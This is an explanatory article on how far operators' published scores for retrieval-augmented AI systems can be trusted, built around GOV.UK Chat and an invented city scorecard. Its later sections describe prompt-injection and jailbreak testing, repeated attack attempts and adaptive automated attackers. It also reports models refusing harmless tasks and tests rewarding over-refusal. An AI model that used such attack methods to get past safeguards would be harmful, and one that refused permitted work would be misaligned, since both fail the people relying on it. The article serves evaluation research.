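# Validity of self-reported evaluation metrics for deployed retrieval-augmented AI systems

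## What are retrieval-augmented systems, and what do their operators report?

A retrieval-augmented system searches a collection of documents and has a language model write an answer from what it finds. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Companies use these systems to answer customers, and governments use them to explain taxes and benefits. Retrieval is meant to address two weaknesses of language models: they can produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations, and their information is limited to their training data. With retrieval, the operator can update the documents without changing the model, and answers can link to their sources. Retrieval makes hallucinations rarer but does not eliminate them, as Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible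 Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, which describes their own assistant for climate laws.

The organisation that runs such a system, its operator, usually tests it too, and many operators publish the results. These include the share of hostile prompts the system withstood, the share of citations found to be correct, and the model's average confidence. Buyers, ministers and members of the public use these figures to decide whether to trust the system. The validity of the figures is how far they support such conclusions. It depends first on what happens between question and answer, because a single figure covers many steps.

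### One question, step by step

In May 2026 the tax expert Dan Neidle asked GOV.UK Chat, the British government's new chatbot, whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot answered that he would stay eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". The scheme has a limit of £100,000, so the chatbot's reason was false even if someone earning exactly that amount is eligible.

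Two public documents describe how GOV.UK Chat processes such a question. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is an engineering post by the Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, and *GOV.UK Chat* is a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025.

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question, including the operator's choice of documents. GOV.UK holds over 700,000 pages, and a filter drops whole documents whose metadata suggest that they contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000. If the page with the answer is not among them, no later step can recover it, and the system should respond that it has no answer. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) draws its list from three systems, in research, teaching and biomedicine.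 The first failure point is missing content, where the system may answer a question even though the documents are only related to its subject and don't contain the answer.

Software then splits each page into passages, or chunks, so that the search can match a question to the relevant part of a page. The Government Digital Service splits pages at their headings and keeps the headings attached, which yields roughly 700,000 passages. Barnett and colleagues point out that very small passages leave some questions unanswerable and very long ones add noise to the answer. Splitting can also remove the context needed to understand a passage. The experts who judged passages for Juhasz and colleagues saw text such as "the minister is responsible for...", with nothing to show which minister. Splitting a childcare page in the wrong place could similarly separate the description of the scheme from its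 income limit.

An embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. GOV.UK Chat first checks each question for personal data such as card numbers, and a language model classifies it as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that the guidance can answer. The embedding model then turns the question into a vector as well. The search compares this vector with those of the passages, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), and returns the *k* closest passages, where engineers set *k*. Passages ranked lower are not used in the answer. *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (2024) names retrieval as the most frequent point of failure. The childcare question suggests why, since a passage on how to apply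 may lie closer to the wording of the question than the one sentence about the limit.

A passage can be similar in meaning to the query without being current or authoritative, so the system ranks the passages a second time. The Government Digital Service weights them by document type at this step. Some systems also trim or merge passages to fit the prompt, which can remove the one containing the answer even though the search found it.

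The prompt sent to the language model contains the operator's instructions, the question and the chosen passages. GOV.UK Chat's instructions are to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. Even when the prompt includes the right passage, the model can misread it. Barnett and colleagues report that this typically happens when the passages are noisy or contradict one another. They also list milder faults: giving a paragraph when the user wanted a table, answering too generally, and leaving something out. Omissions are serious in tax and benefits, because an exception often decides the case.

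GOV.UK Chat links to the pages each answer is based on and encourages users to check them. A link supports an answer only if the linked page matches what the answer says. The British consumer organisation Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot listed Which? as a source on a travel question but used other research instead of its advice.

The last components are guardrails, which are filters that stop unwanted text. GOV.UK Chat has two. One blocks inappropriate questions before generation, and the other uses another language model to check the draft answer for tone, quality and any hint of advice. Filters sometimes let a bad answer through or block a good one, so Juhasz and colleagues record both whether their system answered and whether it should have, given the sources.

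Nobody can tell from outside which step produced the false sentence about childcare. A single accuracy figure would not help, because different faults can give the same figure. If the search finds the right passage for 95% of questions, the model uses it correctly in 95% of those cases, and no answer is right without it, then about 90% of answers are right (0.95 × 0.95). A system whose search succeeds 90% of the time and whose model never errs also gets about 90% right, but only its search needs repair.

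### Who publishes scores, and for whom

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a post for the general public by the British government's Government Digital Service, reports "our latest figure of 90% accuracy across all topics", up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. Subject experts and automated tools rate the answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the inaccurate ones cover part of the question. This strict rule makes the 90% more respectable than it may sound.

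The team reviewed 1,084 question-answer pairs in its web pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions in its app pilot, but does not say whether the 90% accuracy figure comes from either set. It also reports that the chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure counts only the answers given, about 79 of every 100 such questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

The team also counted 508 jailbreaking attempts over the two pilots, meaning attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, and writes in the post that its guardrails "successfully prevented all these attempts". The attempts arose during the pilots rather than in a designed test, so their difficulty is unknown. DSIT writes more cautiously in its record that security testers, including the government's AI Security Institute, found the chatbot resilient overall but noted that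 nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

Later reports of the figures gave less detail. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament, in a written answer available through Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the system had prevented all attempts to get round its safeguards in the October 2025 pilot, but the passage gives no count. At the public launch in May, Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot after more than 15,000 live questions, without giving a performance figure. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British tax charity, then ran a small test on tax questions and found the chatbot less reliable than the 90% figure suggests, according to *Tax Adviser* magazine. A small test on one subject cannot refute an average over all topics, but that average could hide weaker performance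 on tax, which was among the subjects in strongest demand after the soft launch.

In the transparency record, which specialist readers would consult, DSIT filled the model performance field with a description of methods and no scores. The same record describes the chatbot as "beating industry standards"; five months later, the team described its accuracy in a post as "in line with industry benchmarks". The government named no standard in either place, and a widely accepted one may not exist. In their August 2026 review, *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry point to the lack of widely accepted benchmarking standards and to the many studies that define their own metrics.

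Companies that sell these systems publish their scores on product pages. One example is *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent*, from the customer-service firm Intercom, which renamed itself Fin in May 2026 after its AI agent. The page advertises an average resolution rate of 76%, roughly the share of conversations that the agent settles without a human colleague. It also shows the figure 99.9% with the line "Fin's industry-low hallucination rate makes it the safest AI Agent in customer service". Read literally, this would mean that 99.9% of answers contain hallucinations. An earlier version of the page, from when the resolution rate was 51%, labeled the same figure "Accuracy Rate". Accuracy and freedom from hallucination are different, because an answer can be faithful to the documents and still be wrong for the customer who asked.

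Model developers repeat such figures. Anthropic, whose Claude models have powered Fin, cites the 51% in its own marketing, along with a 95% response accuracy rate at Fundrise, an investment platform and Fin client. Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model, but these mostly cover the model itself and not the search index, prompt and filters that an operator builds around it. Vendors bidding for public contracts can also include scores in their tenders, which officials read when comparing suppliers.

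Some operators have few evaluation results to publish. The campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office has no quality check on the text generated by its Asylum Policy Search tool, which the department uses in asylum decisions.

### Safety and reliability

Intercom's line about the "safest" agent conflates safety and reliability, which need separate evidence. Safety means avoiding harm, including under attack, and reliability means consistently answering people's questions correctly. An assistant that refuses every question resists most attacks but is useless, while one that handles ordinary questions well may still be easy to trick. A low hallucination rate on customers' everyday questions is therefore evidence of reliability, but buyers can learn very little from it about how the agent handles attacks.

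The two overlap. Wrong advice on childcare can cost a family money even when nobody is attacking the system. The Government Digital Service lists reliability and "reputational safety" as separate criteria, but it defines reliability narrowly, as consistent performance and answers, and counts inaccurate content among the risks to reputational safety. Juhasz and colleagues measured the overlap in their climate assistant. They wrote a content policy for the assistant, with rules on impartiality and on caution where human well-being is at stake, and used a language model to flag answers that broke the policy. Of the violations it flagged correctly, 67% were in answers that also departed from the retrieved sources. Making the assistant more faithful to its documents would thus have removed many of the policy violations. The remaining third were in answers that passed the faithfulness check, so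 a good score on one property cannot replace a score on the other.

### An invented scorecard

The following operator and all its figures are invented. A city runs a benefits-advice assistant, a retrieval-augmented system that answers residents from the city's own guidance, and publishes this scorecard:

| Reported score | Basis | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% of adversarial tests passed | 196 of 200 prompts | One attempt per prompt |
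| 95% citation accuracy | 950 of 1,000 citations | A language model grades each citation |
| Average confidence 0.91 | 5,000 answers | Mean of one confidence number per answer |

The adversarial test pass rate is the share of deliberately hostile prompts on which a grader (a person, a rule or a language model) judges that the system behaved acceptably. The city uses "citation accuracy" to mean citation precision, the share of citations whose source supports the claim they are attached to. Average confidence is the mean of scores meant to express how likely each answer is to be right.

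The pass rate relates to safety, and the other two scores relate to reliability. None of them measures how often a resident with an ordinary question gets a correct and complete answer. If the assistant left an income limit out of its reply to a parent, much as GOV.UK Chat did, the scorecard would look the same. The parent's question is not hostile, so the 200 prompts may include nothing like it. The linked page may well support every sentence in the reply, and the confidence number can be high.

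## When is a reported score valid evidence?

The city's 98% is evidence of safety only if the 200 prompts and the grader capture what "safe" means for a benefits-advice assistant. Psychologists and political scientists have a similar problem measuring intelligence and democracy, which nobody can observe directly. They use measurement theory, a body of methods for turning such abstract ideas into numbers and checking the results. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who evaluate AI should adopt these methods, because the capabilities and harms of AI systems are just as abstract and people often disagree about how to define them.

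### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is the explicit definition that evaluators choose from those meanings, including what they expect to observe when the concept applies. The measurement instrument is the procedure for observing it, such as a set of prompts, grading instructions and a rule for adding up the results. The measurements are the results of applying the instrument.

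Wallach and colleagues, for example, define a measurement of text that demeans social groups. They narrow the idea to particular groups and then to particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The measurement is the number of such patterns in an output. They ask whether linguists, members of the groups, or paid crowdworkers should do the counting only after they have completed this definition.

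A data protection officer might call the city's assistant safe if it never reveals a case file, while a welfare adviser might also want it never to cost a family money. Suppose the city defines "safe" to mean that, when someone tries to make it misbehave, the assistant does not disclose another resident's data, help with a false claim or insult anyone. The 200 prompts and the grader are the instrument, and the 196 passes are the measurement. The scorecard outlines the instrument and reports the measurement but omits the definition, so a reader can't tell that the city has left wrong advice out of "safe". Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to write the definition down separately so that people without technical training can dispute it. A welfare adviser will have a view on whether omitting an income limit is unsafe, even without one on how the grader's instructions are worded.

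Evaluators often don't define what they want to measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds that studies of attacks on AI systems tend to go straight to prompts, graders and success rates without defining "safety". A definition can also be exact but useless. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which a computer could check without error.

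A good definition makes it possible to state the target quantity, the true rate over a stated population of cases that the score should estimate. Statisticians call it the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues define it for attacks with three ingredients: a population of hostile requests, a criterion *s* that correctly identifies a successful attack, and the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can do. If *x* is a request drawn at random from the population and *r* is the system's response, the true attack success rate is

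α = Pr[*s*(*x*, *r*) = 1].

The city's 0.98 is an estimate of 1 − α. The city got it by using 200 prompts in place of the whole population and a grader's verdicts in place of *s*. Either substitution can make the estimate wrong.

### Precise, repeatable and wrong

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not consistent bias. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with height. If each reading equals a person's true height plus an error, and the errors are zero on average, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging more profiles therefore gives a more precise estimate that is still too high.

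Repeating a measurement can still expose some faults. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Universal Credit, a British benefits system, measured a claimant's monthly income over a period that began when the person applied. The system could count two monthly salaries of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as £2,000 for a single month. If the developers had tried different starting dates, they would have seen the same claimant's measured income change.

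Some American healthcare models that select patients for extra care predicted each patient's future costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Repeating the evaluation would not have exposed this fault, because the model could have predicted costs perfectly and still picked the wrong patients.

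The same can happen to the city's pass rate. Suppose that half the attacks the city cares about are provocations and half are attempts to obtain another resident's data. If the assistant withstands 98% of the provocations and 80% of the data attacks, its true pass rate is 89% (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80). But if all 200 test prompts are provocations, the city will get about 98% every time it runs the test. Adding 20,000 more provocations would reduce the random error but leave the result at about 98%.

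### Types of validity

Researchers sort evidence for validity into types but disagree about how to do it. The psychologist Samuel Messick placed all the types under construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the abstract idea it is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) keeps them separate, partly because a score can predict something useful even when people disagree about what it measures. Five types matter most for the scorecard.

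Content validity is how well the test items cover the concept being measured and nothing else. The city's pass rate lacks it if no prompt tries to extract a case file. Irrelevant items also weaken it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison of attack methods and found questions about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the relevant OpenAI policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. In that comparison, answering a harmless question could make a model look less safe. In the city's test, harmless prompts could instead raise the pass rate, because a grader may well pass ordinary answers to them.

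Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard that people already have reason to trust. If the city offers its 95% citation accuracy as evidence of correct advice, experienced benefits officers could supply the standard by marking the same answers right or wrong. If answers with well-supported citations are right no more often than the rest, the score has no criterion validity for that purpose. Safety may have no comparable standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits criterion validity because its subject has no established gold-standard measures.

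Checking a score against a later outcome tests its predictive validity. The city could check whether officers later correct fewer answers in months with higher average confidence. If the average rises from 0.85 to 0.91 and officers still correct as many answers as before, the confidence score is a poor guide to the quality of advice. Jacobs and Wallach add that the outcome must not already be part of the score. Patients' actual health was a useful check on the healthcare models because the models had not used it. This check showed that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy.

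External validity is whether a result carries over to other people, settings or times. If the city's 1,000 citations all came from answers to questions in English, it has no direct evidence about answers to residents who write in Spanish. The result may also no longer apply after the city rewrites its guidance. Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

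Consequential validity concerns what happens because people use a score. If the council closed its telephone helpline because of the 98% score, residents would lose their protection against errors that no hostile prompt could reveal. That decision would need far more evidence than 196 passes can provide. Salaudeen and colleagues also include the incentive to game a score. Whether consequences are part of validity is contested, and the loss-of-control review excludes them because it examines whether claims are well supported, not how they affect society.

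### How well do researchers check validity?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the question, covers benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers publish for comparing language models. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them to 522 by screening the abstracts. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of those and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring, and the conclusions drawn from it.

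Almost every article had a weakness. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Most articles had one primary reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also excludes tests that companies release without peer review, so it does not measure the quality of operators' scorecards. Those are probably no better, since no referee checks an operator's marketing page.

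Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in detail. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but are more cautious about treating the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". They also note that models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

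### Three claims from one result

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. In their hypothetical medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the usual one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the treatment would help similar patients elsewhere is an inference. The claim that it is superior is an evaluation, which also depends on side effects and perhaps cost.

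"196 of 200 passed" is a descriptive claim. It requires an honest count, and "passed" means only that the grader recorded a pass.

"About 98% of such attacks fail" is an inferential claim. It assumes that the 200 prompts represent a stated population of attacks, that the grader applies the definition correctly, and that residents use the same system the city tested, under the same conditions. If the prompts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 95% to 99%. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for grading errors or missing types of attack. The scorecard also doesn't name a population, so "such attacks" is undefined.

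"The assistant is safe" is an evaluative claim, and its additional premises are partly about values. One is that safety only means resisting attacks, which the childcare example contradicts. Another is that a 2% failure rate is low enough. Many residents might accept that rate if all four failures were rude jokes, but few would if each revealed someone's medical history. The number of attacks matters too, since 5,000 hostile messages a year would produce about 100 successful attacks at that rate. More test prompts could make the 2% estimate more precise, but the city would still have to decide what risk is acceptable and defend that decision.

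The same categories apply to operators' public statements. The Government Digital Service's statement that its guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreaking attempts is descriptive, while Intercom's claim to have the "safest" agent is evaluative.

If a neighbouring city reports 95%, the first city's higher score shows that its assistant is safer only if both scores estimate the same quantity. If the neighbour gives each attack fifty attempts, it has set a harder test, and its 95% may be the better result. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such mismatched scores to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

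### Validity depends on the use

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, in a passage quoted by Salaudeen and colleagues, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The psychometrician Michael Kane developed this view into an argument-based approach, in which the user of a score writes out every step from the test performance to the decision, then looks for evidence for each step, starting with the most doubtful.

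Salaudeen and colleagues apply the idea to AI by asking how far a claim is from what the evaluators measured. The city's citation score can serve as an example:

| Claim | Distance from the score | Main evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the assistant's citations support the attached claim | Same property | The sample covers the relevant questions and settings |
| Most of its advice is correct | A different property that officers can check | Citation scores agree with officers' verdicts |
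| The assistant is trustworthy | An abstract idea | A definition of trustworthiness, and several measures that agree with each other and not with unrelated things |

The 950 supported citations may be good evidence for the first claim but very weak evidence for the third. Agreement between measures also needs careful interpretation. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two scores can agree because they share a fault, as when two crime-prediction models both count arrests as crimes.

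Denny Borsboom and colleagues rejected this view in 2004, arguing that validity belongs to the test itself. On their account, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This is simpler, and it rightly rules out the hibiscus test. But the use-based view is more practical for published scorecards, because an engineer, a minister and a resident can draw three different conclusions from the same 98% score.

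### The case for imperfect scores

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), who work for the Singapore government's technology agency, argue from experience in *Measuring What Matters* that engineers can't wait for a perfect definition of safety, because they change prompts and models frequently and need some warning when a change makes things worse. They wrote 1,600 basic hostile prompts, turned them into 33,600 harder ones with attack templates, and used the collection to test two chatbots before public release. The safety score was the share of safe responses. It gives a rough idea of how a chatbot handles simple attacks by ordinary users, and they don't claim that it can guarantee safety. Since nobody has a general threshold for "safe enough", the first result becomes the baseline for later ones.

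Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them, and that stakeholders became more confident. Finding risks early is a good reason to run even flawed tests, but greater confidence is a benefit only if the chatbots had become safer. Goh and colleagues also warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that the score does not measure usefulness. A poor score need not rule out a launch, because measures outside the chatbot, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely.

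The objection is right but compatible with the use-based view, because watching for regressions requires fewer premises than certifying safety. If the city reruns the same 200 prompts after an update and passes fall from 196 to 180, it has good reason to hold the update back and read the failures, though a fall to 194 could easily be chance. This comparison doesn't require knowing how well the prompts represent real attacks, but the city does need to keep the grader and settings the same and check that the grader is equally accurate on both versions' answers.

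This use does not justify claiming that 98% of real attacks fail, or that the assistant is safer than a neighbour's. A level score is also only weak evidence that an update did no harm, because developers may have tuned the new version on the test prompts, or the update may have made answers to ordinary questions worse.

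## What does an adversarial test pass rate show?

The city's 98% pass rate is one minus the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as another resident's payment history. An attacker can pursue one goal with many messages, so the operator has to decide whether one success in fifty tries counts as a failed test or a 2% failure rate. Operators that decide differently can publish very different percentages for the same system.

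### Four choices behind the percentage

The earlier definition of α, with its population of goals, criterion *s* and conditions, covers a single response. Repeated attempts require a fourth choice, a rule for combining them. Suppose the attacker pursues a goal *x*, drawn at random from the population, and makes *K* attempts, which produce the responses *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. If one success is enough, the rate is

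α(*K*) = Pr[*s*(*x*, *r*ᵢ) = 1 for at least one of the *K* responses],

and the true pass rate is 1 − α(*K*). The city made one attempt per prompt, so its 98% is an estimate of 1 − α(1).

The choice of criterion can change the pass rate even if the grader applies it perfectly. Suppose someone asks the assistant for a neighbour's case file, and it refuses but confirms that the neighbour has an open claim. This response passes if only disclosing a document counts as a failure, but fails if disclosing any personal information does. If six of the city's 196 passes were like this, the stricter criterion would cut its pass rate to 95%.

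Many tests count a refusal as a pass, which favours systems that refuse too much. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both refusal and completion rates for coding requests. Judged by refusals alone, the earlier model Claude Sonnet 5 looks safer, because it refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%. However, Sonnet 5 also completed fewer of the harmless and dual-use tasks (those with both good and bad uses), at 91.55% compared with 99.82% for Opus 5.

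The conditions include what the attacker knows, which parts of the system they can reach, and which protections are switched on. They strongly affect results in tests of prompt injection, where the attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that the system reads. VentureBeat reports that such attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The same setting can also have opposite effects in different environments. In Anthropic's tests, letting Claude Opus 4.8 reason at length before acting cut the share of successful attempts from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser. The city's scorecard gives no conditions beyond the single attempt, so a reader can't tell whether the testers used the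 same assistant as residents, with its filters on.

The population of goals also limits comparisons within a test. Operators often break results down by type of risk, but nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts across types. If the assistant passes 99% of privacy prompts and 94% of fraud prompts, the fraud prompts may just be harder. Chouldechova and colleagues allow an exception when the prompts in each category represent what real users send. The two rates then show which kind of bad behaviour is more frequent in use.

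### What 200 prompts can show

Suppose for now that the city's prompts are a random sample of the right population and the grader makes no mistakes. The familiar way to get a 95% confidence interval is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives 96.1% to 99.9%. This shortcut works badly for rates near 0% or 100%. Had the assistant passed all 200 prompts, the interval would have had no width at all, as if the city had proved that attacks never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. With an observed rate *p*, *n* prompts and *z* = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

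[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For a 98% pass rate on 200 tests, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 95.0% to 99.2%. The failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.0%, and the upper figure is 2.5 times the 2% implied by the scorecard.

A perfect score would also leave uncertainty. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *q* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With no failures in 200 prompts, the failure rate could still be about 1.5%, or 75 successful attacks in 5,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the city would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

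Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions also apply to adversarial tests. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with the strongest protections on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. By the rule of three, the share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. Using all 1,290 attempts would give a limit of 0.23%, but this would be wrong because repeated attempts in one scenario are not independent tests of different scenarios.

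The city may have a similar problem. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, as Goh and colleagues did with their attack templates. If the city's 200 prompts were ten rewordings each of 20 attacks, and all rewordings of an attack succeeded or failed together, the city would effectively have a sample of 20. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. Operators should therefore report how many different attacks their prompts contain.

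### One attempt or fifty

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. What this does to the city's score depends on how the 2% is spread over the prompts:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected pass rate, one attempt | Expected pass rate, 50 attempts |
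| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% for every prompt | 98% | 36% |
| 20% for 20 prompts, zero for the rest | 98% | 90% |
| 100% for four prompts, zero for the rest | 98% | 98% |

In the first row, 50 tries break about 64% of the prompts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). This is the largest share that 50 independent tries can break when the average chance of failure is 2% per try, because spreading that chance evenly across prompts always breaks the most. The last row shows the smallest share. The scorecard is consistent with every row, because a run with one attempt per prompt will produce about four failures in each case.

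The city could easily find out which case applies by sending each of its four failed prompts 50 more times. It should expect about 4 successes in the 200 attempts in the first case, 40 in the second and 200 in the third.

Published results mostly fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, reports that US government testers found their average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when they repeated their attacks.

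The system card for Opus 5 counts successful attacks both by attempt and by scenario. In the coding test, an attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 0.56% of the attempts but at least once in 13 of the scenarios. The pass rate is therefore 99.4% by attempt and 67.5% by scenario. In a similar test where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but all the successes were in a single scenario out of 14, which is a much easier problem to fix. Readers need both counts to see this difference, and few developers publish them. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, Meta did not show how success grew, and Google published no prompt-injection results.

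The right number of attempts, *K*, depends on the city's login rules and monitoring, which the scorecard doesn't mention. A higher *K* isn't automatically more realistic. Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection when they keep trying. If the city blocked an account after five suspicious messages, five attempts would be a sensible number for one account, and about 10% of prompts would break in the table's first row. Someone who could open ten accounts would get fifty attempts.

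Unequal numbers of attempts have misled researchers as well. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that one attack method was better than another, based on success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 on Llama 2 13B Chat. The first method generated 392 responses per prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and used the one that an automatic scorer rated highest. The second generated only one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates are very weak evidence of which method is better. When the researchers repeated the experiment with one response per prompt, the success rate stayed near 0.2 under most of the settings, including many where the best-of-49 rate was far higher.

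They then sent 160 unmodified prompts, with no attack method, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that makes the output very varied. 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In the study that the prompts came from, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the graders differed. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none of these figures describe current models, but a success rate based on many tries still needs a baseline with equally many tries and no special attack.

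### Prompts that attack nothing

Another weakness of the 0.83 is that many of those 160 prompts ask for nothing harmful, as the examples about adult content creators and political activities showed. In the original results, when the prompts were simply sent once each, between 31% and 52% of them "succeeded", depending on the model, and in some categories 80% or more did. Rates that high suggest that the test counted ordinary help as harm.

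Chouldechova and colleagues' notes on each of the ten political prompts show how such items get into a test. Most of the prompts ask whether the model can do something forbidden, without asking it to do it. One asks whether it can generate policy proposals for a candidate, but names neither a candidate nor a policy. Llama 3 asked for more information, which breaks no rule. Another asks for campaign materials without saying that the campaign is political, so the model reasonably took it for marketing. A prompt writer who turns each ban in a usage policy into a question will produce many items like these.

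Harmless prompts could hide a much lower pass rate on real attacks in the city's test. If 150 of the 200 prompts were harmless and the assistant passed them all, it would have passed 46 of the 50 real attacks, or 92%, with a Wilson interval of about 81% to 97%. A reviewer who read even 30 of the prompts would almost certainly notice that many were harmless, which is a strong reason to let reviewers see them.

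### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The city's 200 prompts were written before the test and don't change with the assistant's replies, whereas a real attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next message. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, since a model may withstand those attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Developers can also train models against known attacks.

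The pass rate on an adversarial test depends heavily on the attacker. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, an automated tester it had trained, by having both attack GPT-5.1. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so an operator using only the human testers could have reported a pass rate of 87%, and one using GPT-Red 16%. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on its own copy of a public test, but even if the gap were much smaller, a pass rate couldn't be interpreted without a description of the attacker.

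Pass rates also differ between fixed sets of attacks. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.999 and 1.000 on OpenAI's set of known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of these models, on 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models in a public competition. It found that attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with fifteen. The figures for Anthropic's Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it built this test with outside partners, including British and American government institutes, and ran its own models without their extra safeguards.

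Adaptive tests are harder to describe and repeat, and they vary widely in strength. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacking program had learned from attacks on earlier models, not on Opus 5. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 might have succeeded in more than 13 of the 40 scenarios. The American standards agency NIST argues that security tests must keep changing because real adversaries do, and it favours competitions in which people attack real models and defences.

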